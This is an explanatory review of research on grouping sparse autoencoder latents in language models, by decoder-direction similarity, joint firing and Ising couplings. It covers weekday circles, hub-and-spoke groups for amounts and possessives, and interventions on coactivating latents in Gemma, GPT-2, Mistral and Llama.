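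*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes searching for belief states by dividing decoder directions into 512 or 768 groups and fitting a low-dimensional subspace to each group, instead of comparing directions in pairs. Two perpendicular directions can then be in the same group if they both lie in its subspace. The search keeps only groups with an estimated three or more dimensions, so it looks for structures with more dimensions than a flat circle.

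### Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B's 32 layers, using more than a billion tokens. Each autoencoder had 65,536 latents, which made spectral clustering impractical. So they linked each latent at layer 8 to the two latents most similar to it, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This produced about 2,700 clusters with between 2 and 1,000 members.

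They inspected roughly 2,000 clusters and again found circles for weekdays and months, but no other feature that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. The two circles also contained some additional words, each placed where its meaning would suggest. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lay among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

The plots use rebuilt points, so they show only what the autoencoder has captured. To check the weekday circle against the model itself, Engels and colleagues took Mistral's hidden states for questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and projected them onto the plane found by clustering. These states also formed a circle, and changing a state's position in this plane changed the model's answers.

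The search was sensitive to the similarity threshold. A low threshold merged nearly all the latents into one giant cluster, and a high one broke the weekday cluster into pieces. The weekday cluster stayed much the same across a range of thresholds in between, which the researchers call "reasonably stable". Linking each latent to its three or four nearest neighbours instead of two also made little difference. But the researchers ran this test only on a cluster they already knew about. Other features may need a different threshold, and a search that uses 0.5 everywhere would miss them.

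The threshold also gives a weaker guarantee than the theory requires. Engels and colleagues argue that clusters will span nearly perpendicular subspaces because latents in different clusters have a low cosine similarity. But latents with a similarity just under 0.5 are only about 60 degrees apart, and overlaps can add up when each cluster has many members. In the Mistral version, two latents with a similarity above 0.5 can end up in different clusters if neither is among the other's two nearest neighbours.

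### Why were there so few circles?

Engels and colleagues found three circles in about 500 clusters of GPT-2 Small and two in about 2,000 clusters of Mistral 7B, which is few for a theory about how models represent features in general. They say they don't know why. They suggest that they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, that most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, that their clustering may be too weak, or that there may not be many such features.

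The high-ranked clusters for "such" and "B" make the first of these suggestions plausible. People easily recognise a ring of days because they know the calendar, but they don't know what arrangement to expect for the uses of "such".

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on the number of dimensions in decoder clusters from the same GPT-2 and Mistral autoencoders. For each cluster with more than three latents, it counts the principal components needed to capture 80% of the variation among the cluster's directions. The median cluster had 2.18 latents per component in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. At the GPT-2 ratio, a cluster of 11 latents needs about five dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot would leave out a great deal. But these ratios aren't strong evidence that each cluster represents one shared feature. Even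 unrelated, perpendicular directions would score between 1.25 and 1.5, because the components only have to capture 80% of the variation.

A different clustering method found the weekdays again, along with many interpretable groups that aren't circles. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal study of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, used an algorithm that finds dense regions and labels everything else as noise. In layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, it grouped eight latents that respond to various days of the week or to the word "Yesterday", and a PCA plot of their directions had a shape similar to the one Engels and colleagues found. In layer 0, it grouped 17 latents for compass directions, including four for "north" in its various forms and five for "west".

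The compass cluster suggests another reason for the low yield. An autoencoder can assign several latents to slightly different uses of one word, and their directions will be similar even if they don't form a feature of several dimensions. Clustering by similarity therefore picks up duplicates and related words as well as circles. It can also leave out most latents. In the same study, the algorithm treated more than 90% of Gemma's latents as noise at every layer, and even in the best layer of GPT-2 Small it assigned only about 35% to clusters.

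Bhalla and colleagues provide more direct support for the suggestion that the clustering is too weak. They found that cosine similarity failed to group latents they already knew to be related. Finding few circles with this kind of search is therefore poor evidence that few exist, though it also gives no reason to think they are common.

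## How often do latents fire together, and what do the groups represent?

Latents that represent something together may point in different directions, but they should tend to be active at the same time. Clarke and colleagues therefore grouped latents by the tokens on which they fire rather than by their decoder directions. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, most latents did not fall into any group. The others formed small groups, and in some of these the pattern of activity varies with something recognizable, such as the day of the week, the amount in a phrase like "most of", or the sense of the word "how".

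### From firings to groups

Clarke and colleagues first record which latents fire on each token. In GPT-2 Small, they count a latent as firing only if its value is above 1.5, a cut-off meant to reduce noise. They then count the tokens on which each pair of latents fires together.

A few latents fire on a large share of all tokens, so they have high joint counts with almost everything. To allow for this, the researchers convert each count to a Jaccard similarity, the measure that Engels and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to cosine similarity:

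J(A, B) = n(A and B) / [n(A) + n(B) − n(A and B)]

In the earlier example, latent A fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens, latent B fires on 50, and both fire on 25. Their similarity is 25/125, or 0.2. If we pair B instead with a latent that fires on 900 tokens, including all 50 of B's, the number of shared tokens doubles but the similarity falls to 50/900, or about 0.06.

The most active latents aren't necessarily noise, so downplaying them can hide useful information. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that such latents often reflect something meaningful in the model. Clarke and colleagues noticed that the latents with the most links had directions similar to those GPT-2 Small uses to encode a token's position.

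Jaccard similarity doesn't account for how often two latents would fire together by chance, so it isn't strictly a measure of dependence. Two independent latents that each fire on 90% of tokens have a similarity of 0.82. The similarity also can't exceed the rarer latent's count divided by the more common one's. For A and B, it couldn't be above 0.5 even if B never fired without A. A value near 1 means that two latents fire on almost exactly the same tokens, which suggests that they are duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses the measure to look for duplicates in autoencoders for image models. In one autoencoder for the model CLIP, about 1,700 latents had a similarity above 0.5 with their closest match and were possibly redundant.

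Clarke and colleagues next link pairs of latents and treat each connected set as a group. Most links are very weak, and keeping them all would leave latents with too many neighbours for any groups to stand out. They therefore remove the weakest links, searching for a threshold at which the largest group has no more than 200 latents. Any latent left with no links is isolated.

In Gemma 2 2B, this search first produced a very high threshold because many latents fired together on the special token that marks the start of a text. Clarke and colleagues fixed this by ignoring all special tokens when counting firings. The GPT-2 autoencoders didn't have this problem because their training excluded that token.

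Finally, Clarke and colleagues collect passages in which a group's latents fire and run PCA on the activation values. A token that activates a group of five latents becomes a list of five numbers, with each latent on its own perpendicular axis. The shape of the plot depends only on which latents fire and how strongly, not on their decoder directions, so the corresponding hidden states may be arranged differently. Engels and colleagues instead ran PCA on rebuilt hidden states, so latents with similar decoder directions placed their points close together.

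### Above and below chance

Clarke and colleagues found that rates of joint firing varied much more than expected if the latents were independent. Many pairs fired together far less often than expected, and some more often.

These two deviations are connected. In GPT-2 Small, the number of latents active per token levels off at about 30 as the autoencoder gets wider. If exactly 30 latents fired on every token, each token would have 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 active pairs, whichever latents fired. Because that total would be fixed, if some pairs fired together more often than chance, others would have to fire together less often. The actual number of active latents varies from token to token, so the balance isn't exact, but we should still expect some pairs to fire together less than chance when others fire together more.

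As with rare words, the shortfalls are hard to verify in wide autoencoders. With 49,152 latents, the average latent fires on 0.06% of tokens. Two independent latents that fire this often would fire together less than once in two million tokens, roughly the sample size that Clarke and colleagues describe. In the narrowest autoencoder, with 768 latents, the same calculation gives hundreds of expected joint firings even if only ten latents fire per token, so a shortfall there is much better established.

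Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, measured the correlation between on-off firings for all 210 million pairs of latents in an autoencoder for GPT-2 Large, using 35 million tokens. The average absolute correlation was 0.0023, compared with 0.31 for A and B. Many pairs could still exclude each other, because correlations between rare latents can't be strongly negative. With 64 of 20,480 latents active per token, a typical latent fires on 0.3% of tokens, and two such latents that never fire together have a correlation of only −0.003. The average is also more than ten times what sampling noise alone would produce, so the latents aren't strictly independent, but it doesn't show whether the dependence is spread over many pairs or concentrated in a few.

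Similarly, the grouping by Clarke and colleagues shows that most latents have no link strong enough to survive the cut, which is weaker than their claim that most latents are independent. An isolated latent may still fire with another more often than chance. It may also never fire with another, because such a pair has a Jaccard similarity of zero and can't form a link.

### Width and L0

Clarke and colleagues compared seven autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 49,152. Pairs of latents fired together less often at each doubling. Much of this drop is arithmetic, because once the number of active latents per token has levelled off, doubling the width halves the average latent's firing rate and quarters the rate at which an average pair would fire together by chance. Pairs that fired together more often than chance also became less common as the width grew,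 which is more informative. Groups became smaller too, and the share of latents belonging to any group fell before levelling off.

The limit of 200 latents per group complicates the comparison of group sizes, because a group can hold up to 26% of the latents in the narrowest autoencoder but only 0.4% in the widest. To meet the limit, a wide autoencoder needs sparser links relative to its size, which could make its groups smaller regardless of what the latents represent. But the comparison with chance doesn't depend on the limit and shows the same trend, so the trend is probably real.

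Clarke and colleagues found similar effects of width in the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which Google released for Gemma 2. Autoencoders of the same width are also available with different values of L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and a width of about 16,000, L0 ranges from 22 to 445 active latents per token, and the standard choice has about 80. Groups were smaller on average when L0 was lower.

They also counted the active groups on each token, treating each isolated latent as a group of one. In Gemma, this count was close to the number of active latents, so few active latents share a group on a typical token.

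The trend with width suggests that some groups exist because narrow autoencoders must build specific concepts out of general latents, but it doesn't show that all do. In an October talk on the same project, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke (2024) reported that latents fire together more often than chance would predict even in large autoencoders.

### Amounts in Gemma 2 2B

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one group of latents fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent, the hub, is active in every case. When it fires alone, the phrase is a plain "one of", as in "one of our most popular packages". Three others, the spokes, fire with the hub and modify the meaning. One responds to "one of" when the text gives a total, as in "just one of five members", and the other two respond to "some of" and "all of".

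Combinations of spokes correspond to further amounts:

| Spokes active with the hub | Typical phrase |
|---|---|
| None | "one of" |
| "One of" with a total | "one of five" |
| "Some of" | "some of" |
| "All of" | "all of" |
| "One of" with a total, and "all of" | "each of", "both of" |
| "Some of" and "all of", with "some of" stronger | "many of" |
| "Some of" and "all of", with "all of" stronger | "almost all of" |

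The same latents are active in the last two rows, but their relative strengths differ. As the text moves from "some of" through "many of" and "most of" to "almost all of", the "some of" latent weakens and the "all of" latent strengthens. Joint firing helps to find this group, but describing what it represents also requires the activation values.

To check the pattern, Clarke and colleagues used a simple word search to sort passages into categories, then averaged each latent's activation within each category. The least clear distinction was between "one of" with a total and "one of" without one. They suggest the search may have missed totals mentioned further away in the text.

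Someone who had studied the "some of" and "all of" latents separately could have guessed what a mixture of them would represent. This supports Clarke and colleagues' view that latents in groups remain largely interpretable on their own. The hub is harder to understand in isolation, because its name, "one of", doesn't fit most of the phrases it fires on.

A similar group exists in layer 18, and another in the layer 12 autoencoder with an L0 of 22. The categories in this last group are more distinct, with less mixing between latents. How much the latents mix therefore depends at least partly on how many the autoencoder can use for each token, even for the same language model and layer.

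### Days of the week in GPT-2 Small

Clarke and colleagues looked for latents that fire together in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small and found a group of eight related to the days of the week. Seven of them are spokes that each respond to one day. In the second and third principal components of the activations, the days form a ring in calendar order, much like the ring that Engels and colleagues found by comparing directions.

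This ring has several layers. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a leading space, and the one without might appear at the start of a line or after a bracket. Days with a leading space form a ring around the days without one. Weaker activations, some from abbreviations such as "Mon", lie even closer to the centre.

The eighth latent, the hub, separates the rings. When the name of a day has a leading space, only the latent for that day fires. Without the space, the hub also fires, at about the same strength. The texts that activate the hub most strongly contain "Tuesday", so on its own it seems to be a second Tuesday latent, and a researcher labelling latents one by one would have no reason to connect it with spaces. It is the study's best example of a latent whose role is visible only within its group.

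The hub also explains how this method could find the week at all. The Monday and Thursday latents shouldn't fire on the same token, so they shouldn't be linked directly. But both fire with the hub when the space is missing, so each is connected to the others through it. The links are weak. Suppose the seven days are equally common, a share q of them lack a leading space, and the hub fires on exactly those tokens. The Jaccard similarity between the hub and any one spoke is then

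J = q / (1 + 6q)

If a fifth of the days lack a space, this is 0.09. Even if all of them did, it would be only one seventh, or 0.14, which is lower than for A and B. A threshold of 0.2 would have split up the days of the week, and an autoencoder that handled spaces differently might never have linked them.

The calendar order is harder to explain. Each latent has its own perpendicular axis in these plots, so Tuesday can be closer to Wednesday than to Saturday only because of how the latents activate. If every spoke fired only on its own day, nothing would lead PCA to put the days in order. Clarke and colleagues describe the spokes as specific to their days, but the order suggests that each spoke also responds slightly to neighbouring days, perhaps below the 1.5 cut-off. They don't test this.

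Other groups in the same layer have the same hub-and-spoke structure. The groups for months and years each have a hub that marks a missing space. In other groups, the hub appears to separate "-ise" spellings from "-ize", words ending in "-ist" from words ending in "-ism", or "German" from "Germans". Layer 0 is at the start of the model, and most of these distinctions concern the form of a word more than its meaning.

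### Links, questions and possessives

In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an autoencoder with 24,576 latents has a group of five that fire on the random letters and digits after the slash in shortened web links. Their mean activations vary with the number of characters since the slash, and PCA separates the characters by position. One of the five mostly responds to lower-case letters. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the latents encode position in combination, since the five separate about ten positions. They propose testing this by training one classifier to predict position from the latents and another to predict it from the model's own activations. If a wider autoencoder had one latent for each position, the combination would be a result of the smaller autoencoder's limited width.

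Another group of five latents in the same layer responds to the word "how". Its activity distinguishes between degree ("how difficult this issue is"), manner ("how doctors can ethically use") and direct questions ("How are ya?"). Clear cases of degree and direct questions each have one main latent, while manner has two. In less clear cases, such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement, several latents share the activation.

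A group of latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on possessive endings. According to Clarke and colleagues, three latents respond to different kinds of owner: objects ("the valve's stem"), named people or groups ("Fisher's exact test") and people in general ("the sellers' promise"). In examples that fall between two of these kinds, one latent's activation falls roughly linearly as the other's rises.

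Their latent for people in general may be responding partly to spelling. Every passage they print for it has an apostrophe without a following "s", as in "plaintiffs'" and "defendants'", and two of the passages concern a particular person ("Majors' sex symbol status" and "Jones' portion of the case"). Spelling can't explain the whole group, since the examples for objects include both "valve's" and "axes'", but the three labels are probably too simple.

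### Composition and ambiguity

Clarke and colleagues divide their cases into composition and ambiguity. In composition, each latent contributes part of the meaning, as when one represents Friday and another a missing space. The amounts, weekdays and web links are all examples of this. In ambiguity, the latents represent different readings of a word, and several fire when the context allows more than one reading, as with "how" and the possessives.

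They found composition surprising because the sparsity penalty should be lower when one latent represents "most of" than when two do. But composition needs fewer latents overall. Bhalla and colleagues found a clear example in Llama 3.1 8B, in most of the autoencoder designs they compared. Some latents responded to the last digit of a year, so they fired for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. Ten digit latents and ten decade latents can together represent a hundred years, which would otherwise require a hundred latents.

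Years also show that latents can fire together far more often than chance without representing one irreducible feature. Suppose 1% of tokens are years, spread evenly over a century, and each year activates one decade latent and one digit latent. The latent for the 1980s fires on 0.1% of all tokens, and so does the latent for a final 7. They fire together on 0.01%, a hundred times the chance rate, which gives a pointwise mutual information of 6.6 bits. Among tokens that name a year, however, each fires on a tenth and both fire on a hundredth, as expected if they are independent. They exceed the chance rate across all tokens only because both are limited to years. The definition by Engels and colleagues considers only the tokens on which a feature is active, so the decade and the digit count as separable.

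The same reasoning applies to the weekday group. If every day is equally likely to lack a leading space, the group consists of a ring of days plus a separate on-off feature for the leading space. Clarke and colleagues suggest that latents that need to be interpreted together may span an irreducible subspace, but firing together doesn't prove this. The separability and mixture indices would test it more directly, but the study doesn't apply them to its groups.

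The two categories are also harder to tell apart than the examples suggest. The amounts and the possessives have much the same activation pattern, in which one latent's activation falls as another's rises. We call the amounts composition because "most of" is a definite amount between "some of" and "all of", and we call the possessives ambiguity because an owner is normally either a person or a thing. We can't make that distinction from the activations alone, so we rely on our knowledge of English.

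Clarke and colleagues suggest one way to separate the categories. Groups based on composition should shrink as the autoencoder gets wider, because a wide autoencoder can have a latent for each common combination. Groups based on ambiguity might grow, because finer latents would allow more possible readings. Their measurements of width combine all groups, so they do not test this prediction.

Some evidence also suggests that composition isn't a general rule for latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines how the set of active latents changes under controlled changes to a text's meaning. If latents worked like separate parts, changing one concept should replace only the corresponding latents. This held for artificial inputs to a toy model, but in natural text the changes in active latents didn't match the changes in meaning. The amounts and the weekdays may be unusually orderly cases.

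### Does mixed activation mean uncertainty?

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the "how" group might reveal a model's uncertainty about the meaning of a word. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is correct, the relative strengths of the latents could indicate how much weight the model gives to each possible meaning. That would help detect when a model is uncertain about an instruction.

The main support is that passages with mixed activation also seem ambiguous to a human reader. But the reader sees the words after "how", while GPT-2's hidden state for "how" depends only on the text up to and including that word. "You don't realise how" could continue with "tough this is" or "the machine works". A passage can therefore be clear to someone who has read all of it but ambiguous for the model at "how", or the other way round.

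A better test would compare the latents with the model's predictions. "How" usually precedes an adjective when it means degree and the subject of a clause when it means manner. If mixed activation represents uncertainty, GPT-2 should divide its predictions between adjectives and subjects in roughly the same proportions as the latents' activations. Alternatively, the hidden state may lie between the two latents' directions for some unrelated reason, and the autoencoder needs both to reconstruct it.

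Ambiguity can lead to joint firing only if the autoencoder has separate latents for a word's different senses. In a standard autoencoder for GPT-2 Large, Levinson found a single latent that responded to "too" both in "it was too hot" and in "me too". An ambiguous "too" would activate that one latent, so counting joint firings would not reveal the ambiguity. An autoencoder trained with an added penalty that discourages latents from sharing components had separate latents for the two senses, and also for three uses of "let".

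### Missing members and selected cases

Some groups lack latents that obviously belong in them. The months group in GPT-2 Small has no spoke for May, although an isolated latent for May exists. May is also a verb and a surname, which might weaken its link to the hub, but this is a guess.

In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, a group for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". Two of its latents fire more or less strongly depending on the size of the number, so the group doesn't have one latent per word. The clustering left out "one" because its latent hardly ever fires with the others, even though it is the closest of all to the probe for number words. Clarke and colleagues suspect feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. Grouping latents by joint firing can't recover this kind of relationship.

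Interpreting latents individually can be misleading for ordinal numbers. In layer 21 of Gemma, three latents in a group for "first", "second", "third" and so on all appear to represent "first" when judged by their strongest examples. Clarke and colleagues wrote prompts with equal numbers of each word from "zeroth" to "tenth" and found that only one of the three favoured "first". The other two responded about equally to all the words.

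All the cases come from a search by eye. For Gemma, Clarke and colleagues grouped the latents of four layers and searched the groups of five to seven latents for ones they could interpret. The cases show what interpretable groups can look like, but not how common they are. Clarke and colleagues say that the Gemma groups were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2 Small. In Gemma, the latents that fired most strongly on a group's tokens were also more often outside the group, so a PCA of the group can leave out much of the autoencoder's activity on those tokens.

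The researchers seem to have changed their emphasis. Clarke's October abstract states that only some of the groups can be interpreted one latent at a time, while the December study describes latents as largely interpretable on their own. It is hard to choose between these descriptions without a count of the groups that can and cannot be interpreted one latent at a time.

### Interventions on latents that fire together

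The December study contains no interventions, so it doesn't show that the model uses any of these groups. *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, the funding proposal for the work by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, listed interventions as a "stretch goal" that could provide more conclusive evidence. In a comment on the proposal, Bloom compared autoencoders to a microscope whose images might show "scratches on the lens", and described the project as a study of one such scratch.

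In a later study, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did intervene on latents that fire together, using Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope autoencoders of the same width. They built groups from prompts such as "The capital city of China is". They linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9, and removed any latent that fires on more than 1% of ordinary text. This produced separate groups for the country and the relation, such as being a capital city.

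Setting the China group to zero and amplifying the Nigeria group made the model answer questions about China with facts about Nigeria. Swapping countries this way worked 96% of the time, averaged over questions about capitals, currencies and languages. Swapping the word to be translated worked 75% of the time, and swapping verbs in tasks such as finding a synonym or the past tense worked 48% of the time. Changing the relation was just as reliable for countries and translations, but worked only 23% of the time for verbs.

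Deng and colleagues also found that descriptions of individual latents were a poor guide to what the groups did. None of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a latent whose description mentioned Spain, and some groups for "beautiful" included latents described as about Scotland. A language model wrote these descriptions by summarising each latent's strongest examples, and the same kind of evidence makes the weekday hub look like a latent for Tuesday.

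Unlike the groups in the December study, these run through many layers, and each comes from a handful of short prompts. If two latents each fire only once in a prompt, on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1 whatever they represent. The China group may therefore include every uncommon latent that fires on the word "China", related or not. The results show that latents which fire together can jointly control an answer, but the experiments don't test whether the model uses the finer structure that Clarke and colleagues describe, such as the balance between "some of" and "all of". One could test that by changing the balance while keeping the total activation fixed, and checking whether the model then treats "some of the voters" like "most of the voters".

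## Which measure of dependence finds the right groups?

Both searches began by scoring every pair of latents. Engels and colleagues scored how similar the two latents' directions were, while Clarke and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to score how much their firing overlapped. Different scores can produce different groups from the same autoencoder. The difficult cases are latents that fire very often or very rarely, latents that fire only when another does, latents that never fire together, and latents connected only through a third latent.

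### Scores based on firing

The simplest score is the conditional firing probability, the share of one latent's tokens on which another also fires. In the running example of 1,000 tokens, A fires on 100, B on 50, and both on 25, so the probability of A given B is 0.5 and the probability of B given A is 0.25.

The phi coefficient is the correlation between the on-off firing of two latents:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √( n_A · (N − n_A) · n_B · (N − n_B) )

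Here n₁₁ is the number of tokens on which both fire, n₀₀ the number on which neither does, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers on which only A or only B does. N is the number of tokens, and n_A and n_B are the totals for each latent. The table compares phi with conditional probability and pointwise mutual information for the running example and four other pairs:

| Firings in 1,000 tokens | Probability of A given B | Phi | Pointwise mutual information |
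|---|---|---|---|
| A 100, B 50, both 25 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2.3 bits |
| A 100, B 50, both 50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 3.3 bits |
| A 900, B 50, both 45 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A 1, B 1, both 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 bits |
| A 100, B 50, both 0 | 0 | −0.08 | minus infinity |

In the second row, B fires only when A does. A latent for Tuesday might relate to a latent for all weekdays in this way. The conditional probabilities, 1.00 for A given B and 0.50 for B given A, show that A contains B. Phi is the same in both directions, so it can't show this, and it can't exceed 0.69 for latents with these firing rates. Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity partly to discount such pairs, although containment can be a real relation between a general latent and a specific one.

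In the third row, A fires on 90% of all tokens and is independent of B. Phi and pointwise mutual information are both correctly zero, but the probability of A given B is 0.90. A search that uses only conditional probability would connect A to almost every other feature.

The two latents in the fourth row fired together only once, but they count as a perfect match on every score in the table, so any search needs a minimum number of firings. Pointwise mutual information favours rare latents even when the counts are adequate. Two latents that always fire together score 10 bits if they fire on one token in a thousand, but 3.3 bits if they fire on one in ten.

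In the last row, A and B exclude each other, so their conditional probability is zero, which is close to the value for two unrelated latents that rarely fire. A search for strong correlations would also miss the pair, and a value of minus infinity can't be used as a link strength.

### Activation values and directions

Phi is Pearson correlation applied to on-off values. Pearson correlation on activation values also depends on how strongly the latents fire, so it can miss a group. Suppose two latents fire on the same 30 tokens out of 1,000. Their values are 1 and 9 on ten of these tokens, 5 and 5 on another ten, and 9 and 1 on the rest. Phi is 1 because the latents always fire together, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.39 because one is weak where the other is strong. The "some of" and "all of" latents in Gemma 2 2B show a similar tradeoff in strength.

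Cosine similarity is computed from the latents' directions alone, so firing rates don't distort it. But it can miss groups, because latents that together represent one thing can point in different directions. Sun and colleagues found that many latents that fire very often form pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can only add a positive amount of its direction, so an autoencoder needs two latents to cover both halves of a line. The cosine similarity of these two latents is close to −1, so a search for similar directions would put them in different groups.

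It is also hard to know how similar two directions should be before we link them. If many latents clustered around each curved shape in a model, most latents would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues measured each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in autoencoders for real networks. The similarities were much higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high. In some autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, but these were not typical latents. The share of close neighbours was larger for Inception-v1, an image model.

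### Direct and indirect links

Each of these scores uses only two latents, so it can't distinguish a direct link between them from one that runs through a third. Suppose latent C fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens. When C fires, latents A and B each fire with probability 1/2, independently of each other. When C doesn't fire, they each fire with probability 1/30, again independently.

| Tokens | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
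|---|---|---|---|---|
| C fires | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| C does not fire | 1 | 29 | 29 | 841 |
| All | 26 | 54 | 54 | 866 |

Overall, A and B each fire on 80 tokens and fire together on 26, four times as often as they would by chance. Their phi coefficient is 0.27, and their pointwise mutual information is 2.0 bits. But within each of the first two rows they are exactly independent, so once we know whether C fires, knowing whether A fires tells us nothing more about B.

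Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model to separate the two kinds of link. Physicists developed the model to describe magnets, in which each atom points up or down and influences others. For an autoencoder, sᵢ is +1 if latent i fires on a token and −1 if it doesn't, whatever its strength. The model gives every pattern of firing a probability:

p(s) = (1/Z) · exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum covers every pair of latents, the second covers every latent, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number hᵢ, called the field, accounts for the part of latent i's firing rate that the other latents don't explain. Jᵢⱼ, the coupling between latents i and j, favours patterns in which both fire or neither does when it is positive, and patterns in which only one fires when it is negative.

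The meaning of a coupling is clearer if we look at one latent and hold all the others fixed. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) gives the odds that it fires:

ln [ p(sᵢ = +1) / p(sᵢ = −1) ] = 2 Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ + 2hᵢ

When latent j goes from off to on, sⱼ rises by 2, so the odds that latent i fires are multiplied by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). In the example, the odds of A are 1 to 1 when C fires and 1 to 29 when it doesn't. The factor is 29, so the coupling between A and C is ln(29)/4, or about 0.84. B has the same coupling to C. The factor between A and B is 1, so their coupling is zero.

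A feature's field depends on more than how often the feature fires. C fires on only 10% of tokens, but its field is about −0.07, close to neutral, because A and B are usually off and their couplings to C already make C unlikely to fire.

If the Ising model fits the data, the coupling between two latents is zero exactly when they are independent given all the others. Partial correlations have the same property for jointly Gaussian variables, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that they don't suit latents, whose values are mostly zero and never negative. The Ising model is also the least specific model that matches every latent's firing rate and every pair's rate of joint firing, so it adds no pattern that those rates don't require.

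Fitting it directly is impossible for a large autoencoder, because Z is a sum over every possible pattern. The number of patterns doubles with each added latent, from 8 for three latents to 2^32,768 for 32,768 latents. Bhalla and colleagues instead use pseudo-likelihood, which fits the odds formula for each latent given the others, and add a penalty that removes couplings the data don't clearly support. They then use the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for finding communities in a network, to look for groups of strongly coupled latents. Finally, they run PCA on each group's activations and look for a sharp drop after the first few components, which would suggest a low-dimensional shape.

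The grouping ignores the sign of the couplings, so latents that tend to exclude each other also count as linked. Seven latents that each fire on a different day could therefore form a group even without a hub like the one in GPT-2 Small. The signs are a clue to how the autoencoder has divided up the shape, because couplings are positive between latents that all fire together and negative between latents that each cover a separate part.

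Exclusion is even harder to establish across a whole autoencoder than for a single pair of rare latents. If 64 of 32,768 equally common latents fire on each token, two independent latents have only a 0.7% chance of never firing together in 1.3 million tokens. But the autoencoder has 537 million pairs, so millions of independent pairs would appear exclusive because, by chance, they never fired together.

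The model also accounts only for latents that the autoencoder has. For example, the decade and final-digit latents for years will appear directly coupled unless the autoencoder also has a latent for years in general. A shared topic without its own latent can cause the same error.

Removing an indirect link doesn't necessarily put two latents in different groups. A and B are still strongly coupled to C, so a clustering algorithm would probably put all three together. Removing indirect links helps more when one latent affects many others. If 50 latents all depend on C but are otherwise independent, phi links all 1,225 pairs of them, while the Ising model links each one only to C.

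### Nine latents in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues compared five scores on an autoencoder for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: cosine similarity, conditional firing probability, Pearson correlation of activation values, pointwise mutual information and Ising couplings. They chose colours, days of the week and temperature, three concepts whose representations they had already mapped with labelled text, and took the three latents that best represented each. A good score should be high for pairs of latents within a concept and low for pairs from different concepts.

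Ising couplings and conditional firing probability separated the concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed to separate them. Bhalla and colleagues put pointwise mutual information in neither category.

This test was very small, with nine latents forming 36 pairs, only nine of them within a concept. The researchers judged the results from plots of the scores. Colours, days and temperature are also easy to tell apart. Days and months would have been a harder test, because they have more in common and often appear in the same sentence.

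The choice of latents may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the study, Bhalla and colleagues select a concept's latents one at a time, each time taking the one that explains the most of what the earlier ones left unexplained. If they selected these nine the same way, they would have tended to pick latents with dissimilar directions, because a latent close to one already chosen would have explained little more.

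The test also gives no reason to prefer Ising couplings to conditional firing probability, which is much easier to compute. Conditional probability would have failed if the latents for each concept excluded one another, so its success suggests that latents within a concept often fired together. The case for the Ising model rests more on its ability to handle exclusion and indirect links, and on a test with artificial data.

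For that test, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space and added them together four at a time. They trained autoencoders with 512 latents on the sums and fitted the Ising model without using information about which shapes were present. The couplings formed clear groups that matched the shapes when the autoencoder used roughly 8 to 16 latents per point. When it used fewer, latents represented several shapes at once and the groups were faint, while using more split each shape into several groups.

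### A group for scientific uncertainty

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the Ising search on a whole autoencoder, again for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents and about 64 active per token. They didn't specify which concepts to look for. The search recovered separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, all of which the researchers had already mapped. They don't list days among the recovered groups, although days were one of the three concepts in the smaller test.

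The search also found an unexpected group of latents that respond to uncertainty in scientific writing. The points form a shape along which the degree of measurement error and imprecision varies. Results like this make an unsupervised search worthwhile, since few people would have thought to collect labelled examples of imprecision.

The temperature group shows why it helps to look at latents together. Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of the researchers are based, describes the same work in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026). In its account, one latent is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another concerns extreme heat. They fire at opposite ends of the temperature curve. Each label is reasonable by itself, but neither suggests a scale from cold to hot.

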